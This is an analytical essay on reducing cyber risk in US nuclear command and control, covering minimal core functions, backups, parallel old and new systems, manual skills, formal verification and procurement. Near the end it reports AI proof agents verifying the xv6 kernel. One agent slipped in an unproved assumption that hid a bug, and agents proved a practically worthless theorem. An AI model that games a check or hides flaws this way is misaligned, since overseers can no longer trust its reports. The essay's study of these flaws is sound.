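Geer's argument is weakest on upkeep. The Air Force finished paying for the E-4B command aircraft long ago, but it has to salvage parts for them from a retired airliner. The argument is therefore much stronger for a buried cable or a paper procedure than for a 1970s computer. A sensible programme might keep the old cables and connect new, equally simple equipment to them.

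### What the core has to do

Danzig's rule depends on knowing what the core mission requires. In *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise*, Herbert Lin proposes a way to determine this for nuclear weapons. He argues that designers should first seek fewer added functions, especially for non-nuclear missions. They should then define the *minimum essential functionality*, the smallest set of functions that nuclear operations need. For NC3, this would cover the most important functions of the thin line.

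Lin singles out non-nuclear missions because they add code to nuclear systems without helping the nuclear mission. The F-35's software, for example, supports air combat, electronic attack and surveillance as well as bombing. An aircraft that only had to deliver nuclear bombs could do without some of that code, although the Air Force would need other aircraft for the remaining missions.

A helpful function can also do harm because users don't know about it. *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Leveson, 2019) describes a test by a Navy pilot during a flight to move some missiles. As planned, the pilot aimed at the aircraft ahead and tried to fire a dummy missile. Apparently nobody knew that the software could substitute a better-placed missile for the one the pilot had chosen. An antenna stood between the dummy and its target, so the software fired a live missile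 instead. Leveson, an MIT engineering professor who specializes in safety, points out that no component had failed and that the pilot had followed instructions. Without the substitution function, the accident could not have happened in this way.

Suppliers may include functions that nobody has asked for, and an attacker can reach the code in those functions even if they are never used. NTI's *Reducing the Cyber Threat to Digital Systems*, a paper on civil nuclear plants, attributes part of the problem to companies that believed in "latent capability as a hedge against future requirements".

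Lin expects NC3's designers to make dozens or even hundreds of judgements about what belongs in the core, but he gives only a few examples. The table sorts five functions into required, optional and refused, which are categories Lin doesn't use, and separates his judgements from those that go beyond his. A *required* function is one that the always/never requirement depends on. An *optional* function is useful, but the core must work just as well without it. A *refused* function is one whose benefit doesn't justify the danger of the path it would open into the core or the weapon.

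| Function | Category | Reason | Whose judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticated launch orders | Required | The president cannot retaliate without them | Follows from Lin's reliance on the thin line |
| Recall of bombers | Required | The president must be able to stop a strike, and the message is short | Not discussed by Lin as a separate function |
| Environmental sensors in the weapon | Required | They prevent an explosion outside the conditions of a real delivery | Lin's, even though the sensors add complexity |
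| Damage reports from bombers | Optional | They inform later decisions, but orders can get through without them | Lin suggests that the core might omit them; "optional" goes beyond him |
| Retargeting in flight | Refused | It lets new data reach the navigation computer and the weapon | Lin suggests that the core might omit it; refusing it altogether goes beyond him |

The smallest core isn't always the safest. The environmental sensors, for example, keep a weapon from exploding until it has gone through the physical conditions its designers expect on the way to a target. For a missile warhead, these might include the acceleration of launch. An intruder who sent a false arming signal to a warhead in storage could not produce that acceleration. Removing the sensors would make the weapon simpler but would also remove a safeguard that works even if an attacker controls every computer in the command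 system.

Damage reports are harder to classify as essential or optional. Without them, a president in a limited war may order an unnecessary second strike, so Harvey could reasonably call them essential. They are optional here because satellites or other aircraft might provide the same information, and because the reports flow away from the weapon. The command post can receive them on equipment that has no connection to the launch-order system, so a false report could mislead the president but could not alter an order.

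A bomber may fly for ten hours while the war changes. If the system did not allow retargeting, the president would then have to choose between recalling the bomber and letting it attack a target that no longer matters. A more limited function would avoid much of the risk of retargeting. Before take-off, planners could load four checked targets into the aircraft, and a short code would later select one of them. Testers could try all four codes, but they could try only a tiny fraction of the about 51 billion possible targets if the aircraft accepted any coordinates on Earth to the nearest 100 metres. An attacker who forged a code could still switch the bomber to another of the four targets, so each would have to be one that the president might want to strike.

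### When refused functions come back

Users may recreate a refused function with whatever tools they have. If the aircraft can't receive new targets, a commander in a war might read coordinates over a voice radio and have the crew type them in. This workaround would have none of the checks that engineers would have built into an official function. Lin suspects that some important nuclear databases are ordinary spreadsheets, which suggests that such improvisation is plausible.

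The best response is to find the workarounds before the system enters service. Designers could run exercises without the function, see what the staff do instead, and then supply a small, safe version of whatever they need, such as the four-target code. Engineers could also make the aircraft reject hand-typed targets, but then a crew could not correct a mistake in an emergency. No design removes this problem completely, because crews need some freedom to improvise and may use it badly.

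Danzig expected resistance to his advice. The Langner Group, a security company, quotes his warning that users commonly buy less security than they could because it is expensive, inconvenient and hampers operations. American University's *Book Review*, a graduate student's assessment of Lin's book on the subject, says it is incredibly difficult to convince policymakers to put security first when no major incident has affected NC3 since 1985. The reviewer thinks Lin underuses a better argument, that security preserves functionality. A planner who gives up two fragile functions may have more working functions left during an attack than one who kept everything. This argument seems more likely to persuade a commander than a warning about complexity.

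### Could a fixed core become obsolete?

A core that designers defined in 2026 might be wrong by 2046 because threats change. Lin acknowledges that the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review called for nuclear systems that can adapt as quickly as threats do, and that adapting usually means adding capabilities. Hays goes further, arguing that successful modernization must integrate emerging technologies, particularly AI, in ways that improve resilience and keep meaningful human control.

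The Cold War also gives a reason to doubt that a simple system would be enough today. Cimbala argues in the *Naval War College Review* that relatively linear systems for warning and command sufficed then partly because both sides had so many weapons. If an attack or a broken link cut off some of the missiles, plenty remained. With smaller arsenals, each lost link matters more. As a hypothetical example, suppose a state needs 100 surviving warheads to deter an attack. If it has 2,000, it can lose contact with 95 percent of them and still deter the attack, but if it has 400, it can lose contact with only 75 percent.

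Cimbala's argument doesn't necessarily require more functions, though. A state with fewer weapons needs its links to them to be more reliable, and it could achieve this with several simple routes. The basic task also changes much more slowly than the threats to it. Crews in the 1960s had to receive an order and check that it was genuine, and crews in the 2040s will too, although with different radios and codes. The core's list of functions can therefore stay fixed while engineers replace the equipment that performs them.

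Designers can also prepare for change by leaving spare power, cooling and physical space for future equipment instead of installing unused functions. This spare capacity gives an attacker nothing to exploit. Adding a function later takes longer than switching on code that is already there, but designers would have to justify each addition against an existing threat. The list should also allow removals. If a better satellite makes bomber damage reports redundant, engineers could remove the reporting software.

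Leveson agrees that compromises in functionality will be necessary, and she would prohibit AI in NC3 because nobody can yet show that it is trustworthy enough. But she doubts that simplification alone will work, because making a system simple enough to be safe might require leaders to give up more of its goals than they would accept. She thinks it is more realistic to remove as much complexity as possible and use much more powerful methods to analyse the rest. Lin's core could reduce the disagreement, since leaders would have to accept strict limits only on a small part of the system. Leveson's rule against AI could apply to that part, while Hays's AI tools could be used elsewhere.

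### A simple system first, and another in reserve

Lin would build a fairly simple working system from the minimum essential functions, and engineers could later add other functions to it. The minimum essential functions could also form an entirely independent backup.

Building the simple system first helps partly because it can be tested earlier. If the Pentagon orders everything at once, nobody can test the launch-order software in its final form until the last function is ready. If the core instead enters service five years before the retargeting and planning tools, operators can spend that time finding its flaws. Engineers can also check each new function by running the core with it switched on and off. Any difference in how the core handles an order means the function has affected something it shouldn't. Borja and Ramana likewise want designers to incorporate security principles from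 the start, since doing so during testing or after deployment can be costly.

A simple system with ten additions is no longer simple if the additions share its memory, processors and database. If they can read from the core but never write to it, a flaw in a planning tool can't directly change a launch order. A wrong recommendation from the tool could still lead the president to give a bad order.

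The independent backup would take over if an attack disabled the main system. It might have different processors, different code and its own communications links. These differences would follow Danzig's advice to avoid a monoculture, in which everything runs on the same system. Even with them, independence is hard to achieve, because two teams that work from the same specification can copy the same mistake from it.

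A backup also adds another path for a forged order, but a small backup adds little risk. At the invented rates used earlier for leftover flaws, a 10,000-line backup would add half a percent to the flaws in a main system of 2 million lines, as long as the backup doesn't run on a large commercial operating system.

Rarely used backups can fail without anyone noticing, for example when a battery dies, a code expires, or the only technician who understood the receiver retires. Suppose such a fault occurs once every five years on average and stays hidden until the next test, when technicians repair it at once. The table shows how often the backup would be broken when needed, and how often both systems would fail if an attack disabled the main system one time in ten, independently of the backup's condition.

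| Time between tests | Chance that the backup is broken | Chance that both systems fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.8% | 1 in 1,200 |
| 1 year | 9% | 1 in 107 |
| 10 years | 57% | 1 in 18 |

Frequent testing is therefore very important, which is why Geer insists on a *continuously exercised* option. This conflicts with Harvey's idea of a secret command system that stays offline until an emergency. Regular exercises would keep the equipment and staff ready, but each transmission could help an adversary locate the backup. Testing most of the equipment indoors, without transmitting, would reduce the exposure but leave antennas and long-distance links untested. Given the figures in the table, a secret system tested once a decade would probably be broken when operators needed it. An occasional visible exercise seems less risky, and could also help deterrence by showing an adversary that the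 backup exists.

### Running the old and new systems together

The old NC3 system has never failed catastrophically, and operators have spent decades correcting its problems. No new system can have that record because, as Lin writes, "it takes 3 decades to develop 30 years of operational experience". He therefore wants a modernized system to behave as the old one would in the same situation. He also proposes running old and new components in parallel for an extended period while operators check the new outputs against the old.

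The same radar data could go to both the old and new systems. If the new system reported twelve missiles and the old one reported none, officers would have to find out why before relying on the new one. They could also replay recorded data from past false alarms, including those of 1979 and 1980, to see whether the new software makes a mistake that operators of the old system have already learned to catch. The equipment that compares the outputs should only receive data, through one-way links, because otherwise it would connect the isolated old system to the new network.

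Lin (2021), in *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons*, would keep comparing the old and new systems until the new one has proved reliable, but that takes a long time. Ten comparisons a day would give officers 3,650 results after a year. If none showed a disagreement, they could be 95 percent confident, by the 3/*n* rule, that the systems disagree in fewer than about 1 in 1,200 cases of the same kind. After ten years without a disagreement, the figure would be about 1 in 12,000. Nearly all those cases would come from peacetime, so officers would learn little from even a perfect record about how the new system behaves during an attack.

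Lin admits that running both systems for years would need more people and money, but he thinks it would be worth it. The Congressional Budget Office expects the Pentagon to spend about $75 billion over ten years to operate and sustain its command and warning systems. If parallel running meant keeping a tenth of that equipment for five extra years, it would cost nearly $4 billion, less than 3 percent of the $154 billion planned for the whole enterprise. The shortage of people may be harder to solve, because the Air Force's scarce nuclear specialists would have to maintain the old equipment while learning to use the new. Limiting the comparison to warning data and launch orders would save staff and money.

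A more fundamental objection is that the old system can't check functions it never had. It produces nothing to compare with a continuously updated strike plan or an AI forecast of an adversary's reaction. It may also miss a new kind of missile that the new sensors can detect. If it repeatedly misses such missiles in tests, officers might start ignoring it, even when the new system is wrong. For new functions, the Pentagon would need other checks, such as a small program written by a separate team or a planner who works through a sample of cases by hand. If no independent check is possible, that is a good reason to keep the function out of the core.

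Parallel running is also much better at finding accidental faults than sabotage. Malicious software could produce correct outputs for ten years and alter them only in a real crisis. Comparing the two systems would catch the change only if the old one were still running. This is a reason to keep a small part of the old system running permanently, perhaps as the independent backup, instead of switching everything off once the new system has passed its trial. It would have to be small because the supply of spares won't last.

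### Keeping people able to take over

Lin also wants people to retain the ability to do a minimal set of automated tasks by hand. His example is planning the in-flight refuelling of bombers. A computer can do this more efficiently, but a planner who knows how to do it can check the computer's plan and take over if an attack disables the computer.

The check can be simple. A bomber on a 14-hour flight might take off with fuel for nine hours and receive enough from a tanker for another six. This leaves an hour to spare if it meets the tanker before the ninth hour. If a corrupted database schedules the meeting for the tenth hour, a trained planner will see the error in seconds. If the corruption instead cuts the tanker's delivery by 15 minutes' worth of fuel, the planner probably won't notice, but the bomber can still finish its flight. Rough checks are useful because they catch many of the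 most harmful errors.

The planner also needs a separate source of data, because a hand calculation based on the same corrupted list of tankers would repeat the computer's error. A paper copy of the previous day's list would be slightly out of date but would make it easier to notice that half the tankers had moved overnight.

Aviation provides the best evidence that such skills fade. Geer cites the journalist William Langewiesche, whose work on the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447 found that pilots who rely on automation lose some of their manual ability and awareness of the flight path. Automation also reduces their workload when there is little to do and increases it when there is a lot. A refuelling planner could have the same problem, doing almost nothing by hand for years and then having to plan for dozens of bombers during an attack.

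The remedy is to practice doing the work by hand. In 2013 *Aviation Week* proposed that airline crews log a minimum number of hand-flown take-offs and landings every six months, and a command post could set a similar minimum for manual planning. This practice takes time from a staff that is already short-handed, and manual planning could not keep up with software that continuously revises strike plans. Lin therefore asks for only a minimal set of manual tasks. If nobody can perform even a reduced version of a function by hand, commanders should know in advance that they will lose it completely when the software fails.

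Engineers have to design systems so that manual control is possible. Lin notes that they have not always done so, citing a news report about a Navy "smart ship" that software glitches left unable to move. The separability condition he later set for AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* serves the same purpose. Manual control also requires staff who have worked without the software.

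### Systems that went without

CSBA, a defence think tank, observed in 2012 that most countries and businesses accepted losses from cyberattacks as a normal part of operating, and that few had abandoned their reliance on information networks. CNAS, the think tank that published Danzig's report, says that military forces with almost no digital technology have great difficulty commanding units over the horizon, moving large amounts of data or conducting mobile operations. A state with mobile missiles and submarines could hardly accept these difficulties, so the useful examples are those that limit digital functions only partly.

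The closest nuclear example is the set of safeguards against accidental detonation inside the weapons. Leveson reports that their designers avoided software and complex designs, and relied on simple mechanical devices and three principles. *Isolation* keeps stray electricity away from the detonators. *Incompatibility* means that the arming signal has a pattern that an accident is very unlikely to reproduce. *Inoperability* means that vital parts stop working in a fire or crash before the barriers around them fail. American bombers carrying nuclear weapons crashed at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near Thule in Greenland in 1968, and neither crash caused a nuclear explosion.

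This record is encouraging but limited. Engineers developed much of the modern approach after those two crashes, so the crashes are better evidence for earlier safeguards, and perhaps for luck. American University's reviewer counts 32 American nuclear weapons accidents without a nuclear detonation. Even if all 32 had tested the same safeguards, the 3/*n* rule would show only that the chance of a detonation per accident was probably below about 9 percent. The designers were also guarding mainly against fire, impact and stray current rather than an attacker who searches for weaknesses.

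Limits on a system's functions can erode over time, as they have in civil nuclear plants. According to NTI, the designers of second-generation reactors kept safety systems mainly analogue while other industries were adopting digital controls. Newer plants added more sensors and communications, and later connections for office forecasting, remote access by suppliers and internet gateways. They now have tens of thousands of connected devices, and often no single person or organization fully understands the network. Some nuclear security specialists are responding by severely limiting functions and connections where an attack could have unacceptable consequences. NTI leaves open how far to take this approach and how to measure whether it works.

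NORAD also gave up a function when it barred training tapes from its main warning system after the 1979 alarm. The restriction was sensible, but removing a function prevents only the failures that depend on it, and a failed chip still caused false warnings the next year.

The Netherlands gave up electronic voting for fear of tampering. Activists showed in 2006 that they could manipulate the country's voting machines, and the government returned to paper ballots in 2008. The Dutch have held national elections on paper since then, although counting is slower. Election results and most peacetime nuclear planning can wait until morning, but officers have only minutes to assess a missile warning.

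## Building functions that can be verified

Leaving out a function removes its flaws, but planners also lose its benefits. The alternative is to build functions so well that adding more creates no risk. In *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise*, Lin makes an exception for better programming tools. The strongest candidate is *formal verification*, a mathematical proof, checked by computer, that a design or program meets its written specification. Unlike a human review, a proof leaves none of the flaws that the specification rules out, however long the program is. But someone has to be able to write the proof, and the specification has to be right.

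### Two officers and one message

A hypothetical command-post controller may release a message only after two officers have authorized it. An engineer models it with three yes-or-no facts: whether officer A's valid authorization has arrived, whether officer B's has, and whether the message has been released. The specification is that if the message has been released, both authorizations have arrived. Only four events can change these facts. Officer A's authorization can arrive, officer B's can arrive, an operator can press "release" (which works only if both authorizations have arrived), or an operator can reset all three facts to "no" for the next message.

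Three yes-or-no facts have eight possible combinations. A *model checker*, a program that explores a design exhaustively, starts with all three facts set to "no" and tries every event. It then does the same from each new combination it reaches, until it finds no new ones.

| A authorized | B authorized | Message out | Specification | Can the controller get there? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Allows it | Yes (start) |
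| Yes | No | No | Allows it | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | Allows it | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No | Allows it | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Allows it | Yes |
| No | No | Yes | Forbids it | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Forbids it | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | Forbids it | No |

The controller can reach five combinations, and the specification allows all of them. Checking these five covers every possible order of events, including sequences of a million button presses that nobody would think to test.

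The officers then ask for one more function, the ability to withdraw an authorization. A withdrawal can't bring back a message that has already gone, so the specification has to change to require both authorizations to be in effect at the moment of transmission. The programmer might also split the release into two steps, so that the controller checks the authorizations and transmits a thousandth of a second later. The model checker would then report a sequence that breaks the rule, in which A authorizes, B authorizes, the controller checks, A withdraws, and the controller transmits. A tester would be very unlikely to find this sequence, because the withdrawal has to fall within that thousandth of a second. The programmer can fix the design by making any withdrawal cancel the check.

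Real programs have too many combinations to list, since even a hundred yes-or-no facts can combine in about 10³⁰ ways. Engineers can instead prove an *invariant*, a statement that is true at the start and that no single event can make false. In the original controller, the specification is an invariant because no message is out at the start, "release" works only with both authorizations, a new authorization can't break the rule, and a reset clears everything. The engineer has to check only four kinds of event, however many combinations they can produce.

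The proof covers only what is in the specification, which is the "never" half of the always/never requirement. Computer scientists call this a *safety property*. A controller that ignored every button would also satisfy it, because it would never release anything. The "always" half, that a properly authorized message eventually goes out, is a *liveness property* and needs its own proof. The model also assumes that any code accepted as valid is genuine. If the routine that checks the officers' codes accepts a forgery, the controller will release the message even though the theorem still holds.

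### Why weapon designers want proof

Epifanovskaya, a former systems engineer in the US nuclear weapons complex, thinks that digital weapons can't meet their safety standards without such proofs. The standards limit the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion to one in a billion in routine conditions and one in a million in abnormal ones, such as a fire. In her example, a program with only four 32-bit variables has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, and trying them all at 1,000 a second would take about 10²⁸ years. Ordinary tests mostly show that a program does what it should, while the "never" requirement covers everything it must not do.

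She doesn't think designers can simply return to analogue weapons. Bombers such as the B-21 communicate through digital interfaces, so their weapons must too. Programmers can also fix a software fault by changing a few lines, while a new custom chip can take months. She proposes "design for test", which means writing software from the beginning in a form that engineers can analyse mathematically.

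To guard against sabotage, Epifanovskaya also proposes building test sensors permanently into every weapon, so that the test and wartime versions match. The United States flies test versions of its weapons with the nuclear explosive removed and sensors added, and the sensors require changes to the circuits. Malware could detect those changes and stay dormant until a real mission, in a similar way to how the WannaCry ransomware of 2017 hid from analysts. Permanent sensors would remove an obvious clue, although a test weapon would still lack its nuclear explosive, and the sensors would also need verification.

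### Devices small enough to prove

Sandia's engineers have tried to build devices they can prove secure, partly by keeping them small. Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia secure processor* (2003) describes a chip that directly runs programs in Java, a language that prevents some common programming mistakes. According to Sandia Lab News' *Labs develops its first custom processor, the Sandia Secure Processor*, the chip was to be used first in the coded locks that prevent unauthorized use of weapons. It had about 40,000 logic elements and ran at 50 megahertz, which was slow even then. The equivalent of three full-time employees designed it over three years. Because Sandia owned the whole design, its engineers could analyse it "to any level of detail", and they hoped to prove mathematically that it worked securely.

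They also restricted what the chip could do. An ordinary Java system can load new pieces of a program while the program runs. Wickstrom (2004), in *An abstract class loader for the SSP and its implementation in TL*, explains that Sandia's tools could do most of this loading work beforehand, which greatly simplified the processor and made it faster. He was still exploring whether engineers could formally verify the loading software, so the project is better evidence of what designers gave up to make proof possible than of a finished proof.

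By 2023 Sandia was verifying weapon firmware, the software built into a device, in a series of steps. Morris Wright, Armstrong and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Methods*, describe how an analyst translates a written specification into a precise diagram of states. Engineers then prove that the more detailed specification for each device agrees with the one for the whole system, and that the device's code agrees with its specification. A compiler called CompCert, which has its own proof of correctness, turns the code into machine instructions. The analyst does the first translation by reading a Word document, and no comparable proof covers the linker, which joins pieces of a program together. Morris Wright and colleagues consider an arbitrary technique applied to an arbitrary design "doomed to failure", and stress that the design has to suit the method.

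Another Sandia design does not require proof that its software is correct. McGovney and Jensen, in *Secure Embedded System Design Methodologies for Military Cryptographic Systems*, assume that the software will fail and rely on a simple circuit that activates nothing until two processors send it identical signals. Each processor stores only its own scrambled version of the correct signal, which the right password unscrambles. If a fault makes both processors skip the password check, they will almost certainly send different data, and the circuit will lock the system. The chance of an accidental match is 1 in 65,536 for a 16-bit signal and about 1 in 4.3 billion for a 32-bit one. These odds apply only to accidents, because a saboteur who controlled both processors and knew the signal could send it from each.

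### A kernel and a helicopter

The best-known proof of a practical operating-system component is that of seL4, a *microkernel*, or small core that controls the hardware and keeps programs apart. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that seL4 has about 10,000 lines of C code and 480,000 lines of proof. Its developers spent two person-years designing and writing it, eleven proving it correct, and another nine improving their methods and tools. It passed messages between programs only about a tenth slower than a comparable unverified kernel.

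DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used seL4 in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS). At the start, a team of professional hackers took control of a small quadcopter in flight. Researchers then rewrote much of its software, producing about 80,000 lines of what they called high-assurance code. They proved several properties of the system, though they did not prove every line fully correct. They proved that the aircraft would discard any malformed or unauthenticated message. They also proved a liveness property, meaning that any proper message that reached the aircraft would eventually affect the motors, although jamming could still stop a message from arriving. The hackers had the source code and six weeks to break in, but they failed.

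In the next phase, the researchers added an unverified camera program and used seL4 to separate it from the critical software. They gave the hackers full control of the camera's compartment. An attack in flight destroyed the camera program but did not affect the flight controls. The hackers also failed to break out of the equivalent compartment on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two pilots. Later, the researchers installed a camera already infected with malware, and a small verified program still kept the helicopter inside its permitted area.

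These results are impressive, but six weeks is short compared with the years a rival state might spend. The rules also excluded physical attacks and assumed the hardware was correct. The researchers had given up some functions too. The first secure quadcopter had only about 80 percent of the original's satellite-navigation functions. Fisher and colleagues advise developers not to try to verify everything. They also advise against verifying existing software, because it is easier to design a program and its proof together.

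Congress later directed the Pentagon to study the programme's methods, according to Fisher's *Formal Methods at Scale*. DARPA says the tools have since moved into parts of the government and into the defence and commercial industries. Neither development shows that NC3 runs on verified software. At Sandia, Evans (2022) found in *Oses for High Consequence Applications; Might SeL4 benefit Nuclear Weapons?* that seL4 met many of the laboratory's needs but required a memory-management unit, circuitry that keeps programs out of each other's memory. Sandia's chips had no room for one. The chips ran at 5 to 10 megahertz, and Evans compared the control systems' complexity to a dishwasher's. Evans wanted an operating system partly because "adding functionality is combinatorial", meaning that engineers must show that each new capability won't make any of the others miss a deadline.

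### When AI writes the proof

Eleven person-years of proof may be practical for a kernel, but hardly for every function that planners want. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (March 2026) still used a theorem about seL4 to illustrate why language models struggled with proofs about real software. Later that year, two MIT researchers, Kaashoek and Zeldovich, used AI agents to verify an entire small operating-system kernel. The project, described in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), took 102 days and cost less than $3,000 in AI subscriptions, not counting rented computers and the researchers' time.

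The kernel, xv6, is a 6,657-line teaching system that was not designed for verification, so the result weakens the HACMS advice against verifying existing software. The agents wrote most of the 1.6 million lines of proof. The proof covers several processors running at once, interruptions at any moment and sudden power failures. It applies to the finished machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. Even if both researchers worked every day, the project took less than one person-year, or about an eighth of seL4's proof effort per line. The comparison is rough because the two proofs cover different things. The xv6 proof does not show that one program can't leak data to another, as seL4's does for suitable configurations. It also covers only safety properties, which correspond to the "never" requirement for nuclear weapons but not the "always" requirement.

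The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6. In one case, developers had tested the kernel only on an emulator, a program that imitates the hardware. The emulator started with a setting turned on that real chips following the standard would leave off, so the kernel worked in every test but could have failed on a real machine.

The agents were also quick to repair the proof when the kernel changed. Even a small change to the source code moves instructions around in the compiled program and breaks parts of the proof. Kaashoek and Zeldovich measured 25 such updates, which took a median of 35 minutes of agent time and at most 12.2 hours. This could speed up recertification. A nuclear programme might be able to replace weeks of software tests with a day of proof repair, though it would still need its physical tests.

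AI can also write much larger proofs. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents produced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines, about eight times as many as the xv6 proof, and includes 29,500 intermediate theorems. But Fermat's theorem is much easier to state than the correct behaviour of a kernel. Anthropic's researchers defined the goal in a single line, and software confirmed that it matched the statement in a standard mathematical library. For xv6, the definitions behind the main theorem take up 4,627 lines, about 70 percent of the length of the kernel, plus some 21,000 lines describing the processor. People have to understand those definitions to know what the agents have proved.

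At one point the xv6 agents had proved a practically worthless theorem about recovery from power failures. It assumed that the computer restarted each time with a fresh copy of the original disk, so there was nothing to recover. An agent had recorded the problem in a long design document, but the researchers had not read it in full and discovered the problem only when they asked whether the project was finished. Another agent changed the kernel and added an unproved assumption, which concealed a bug the agent had not noticed. A proof checker accepts such assumptions, so somebody has to look at the list of them.

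A command system of 2 million lines would be about 300 times as long as xv6. If the effort grew in proportion, the AI subscriptions would cost under $900,000, which is trivial for the Pentagon, but experts would have to type about 48 million words of instructions, compared with about 160,000 for xv6. Reusing the processor model would reduce the work, while interactions between functions could increase it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found the agents good at completing proofs but poor at choosing the concepts that keep a large proof manageable, so a shortage of expert time would probably limit the work before a shortage of money did.

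AI has nevertheless eased the trade-off for functions that engineers can specify exactly. For a bomber that accepts new targets in flight, engineers could prove that its software discards malformed messages, that a recall always overrides a retargeting order, and that the aircraft accepts only targets on an approved list. These proofs would remove much of the reason for refusing the function, although the software would still accept a wrong target if it were on the list.

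### What a proof leaves open

**Wrong specifications** are harder to avoid than Epifanovskaya's main example suggests. She compares an English description of a thermostat with an equation, which is shorter and easier to check. But Fisher and colleagues point out that nobody can concisely write down what it means for a microkernel to be correct. Attack warning is even harder to specify. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles after sunlight reflected off high clouds. Huffman (2019), in *Safety Threats from Electronic Products*, recounts that the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted the report partly because ground radar had detected nothing and five missiles seemed too few for an attack. If the specification had required the software to report any light of that brightness and pattern, proving that the software met it would not have prevented the false alarm.

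A proof about software also assumes that the hardware behaves as modeled. Kaashoek and Zeldovich compared their model with an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated processor, and 77 tests revealed 35 discrepancies. Many were harmless, but one showed that the model wrongly assumed a disk would always carry out requests in order. They corrected the model and the proof. Radiation can make even a correct chip malfunction, which matters for equipment that has to work during a nuclear war. In *Formal Verification of High-Consequence Controls*, Armstrong, Hulette and colleagues propose simulating how radiation disturbs a circuit and including those errors in the proof.

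Deliberate tampering is harder to model. Huffman lists several people who could add a malicious circuit to a chip, including a supplier of ready-made designs, the maker of the design software and a worker at the factory. The circuit might respond only to a rare sequence of signals, so ordinary tests would miss it. Sandia reduces this risk by making its own chips, but Morris Wright and colleagues expect designers to come under pressure to use untrusted commercial parts because of cost and performance.

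Verification tools can also contain errors. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows how a bug in Lean, the program that checked Anthropic's proof, let a very short false proof pass. The bug has since been fixed by Lean's developers and gives no reason to doubt Anthropic's result, but a saboteur could exploit a bug like it to get a bad program approved. A second checker helps catch such errors. When Kaashoek and Zeldovich had an agent move their work from another proof system to Lean, the agent found that the tool for translating the processor model into Lean had changed the model's meaning.

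Even so, verified parts have a good record. Fisher and colleagues cite a test that found 325 bugs in various C compilers. In CompCert, the bugs were in an unverified section and in the hardware model, while testing that used six years of processor time found none in the verified middle section. Engineers at least know to look for the remaining errors in the parts that the proof doesn't cover.

The proof also doesn't cover human procedure. The two-officer controller can't detect whether one officer has stolen the other's code. Removing a physical safeguard because a program seems reliable is also unwise. Between 1985 and 1987 the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses, several of them fatal. Huffman notes that an earlier model had the same software defects, but its hardware safety devices prevented overdoses. The manufacturer left those devices out of the Therac-25.

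Machine-learned components are the hardest to verify because engineers can't write an exact specification for them. Nobody can define "an attacking missile" in terms of every possible pattern of sensor readings, the way a programmer can define a valid authorization. If anyone could, there would be little need to train a model. Engineers can instead contain the model, as the HACMS researchers contained the camera program, and prove that the model's output reaches a display but never the launch-order system.

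A program confined to a *sandbox*, a compartment that limits what it can change, can still mislead the person at the display. A warning program, for example, could show a fake attack. The xv6 proof covers an untrusted program running in a sandbox, but once a user starts such a program, the theorem doesn't cover what appears on the screen until the computer restarts, because the program could display a convincing fake of the system's own prompt.

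## Who decides what the system must do, and who checks it

A proof can show that a program meets its specification, but people have to decide what to specify. For American nuclear command systems, the officers who want a function generally don't control its funding, and the services that do have other priorities. Congress has passed many provisions on checking the systems' security, but very few on which functions the systems should have.

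### From a request to a working system

If STRATCOM wants bomber crews to send back damage reports, it can ask for that function, but the Air Force buys the bombers. According to Lin's *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise*, STRATCOM has to negotiate a system's requirements with the service's acquisition officials. The Air Force then puts the cost in its budget, Congress approves the money, a contractor builds the equipment, and testers and certifying officials decide whether it is ready for nuclear use.

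Vague requirements can weaken a system's security before any code is written. Testers can check whether a system meets the requirement "the aircraft shall discard every unauthenticated message", but "the radio shall be secure" gives them nothing to measure. Dumbacher and Stoutland (2020), in *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Modernization*, found new or upgraded digital components in 41 of the 46 American programmes they examined. Security work had often lagged behind acquisition, and pressure to meet cost and schedule targets had sometimes reduced performance and reliability. They recommend that every digital system meet clear security and reliability thresholds before it joins the nuclear enterprise. A programme that missed its security threshold could not finish, which would give security roughly the same standing as cost.

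Lin points out, citing GAO's 2018 review of weapon systems, that the Pentagon sometimes couldn't examine a system thoroughly because it lacked access to proprietary software. The Air Force therefore has to secure the right to inspect the code when it signs the contract, years before testers need it.

Testing comes late, when delay is expensive. Suppose testers find a flaw two months before delivery and the repair would take eight. Waiting for the repair would make the equipment six months late, which everyone would notice. The programme manager could instead accept the flaw and promise a later fix, and nobody may notice the harm until an attacker exploits the flaw. Lin writes that commercial software developers usually put delivery dates ahead of security, and he sees no reason to expect military programmes to avoid the same pressure.

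He therefore wants friendly hackers to attack systems often and with the freedom of a real adversary. He also wants their reports to go to overseers as well as to programme managers, who have an incentive to neglect the problem. He once observed an Army exercise in which the opposing force was supposed to innovate as it saw fit, but its hackers told him they were tightly constrained.

The pressure for speed has probably grown since Lin wrote in 2021. The Pentagon adopted a strategy in January 2026 to accelerate its use of AI, and a month later more than 60 specialists met in Washington to discuss AI and nuclear risk. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), a summary of the meeting, says testing lags behind the development of new uses. Policymakers often don't understand the models well enough to write precise rules, and developers often don't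 understand nuclear operations well enough to anticipate how their models might behave there, so neither group alone could write a good requirement for an AI warning tool.

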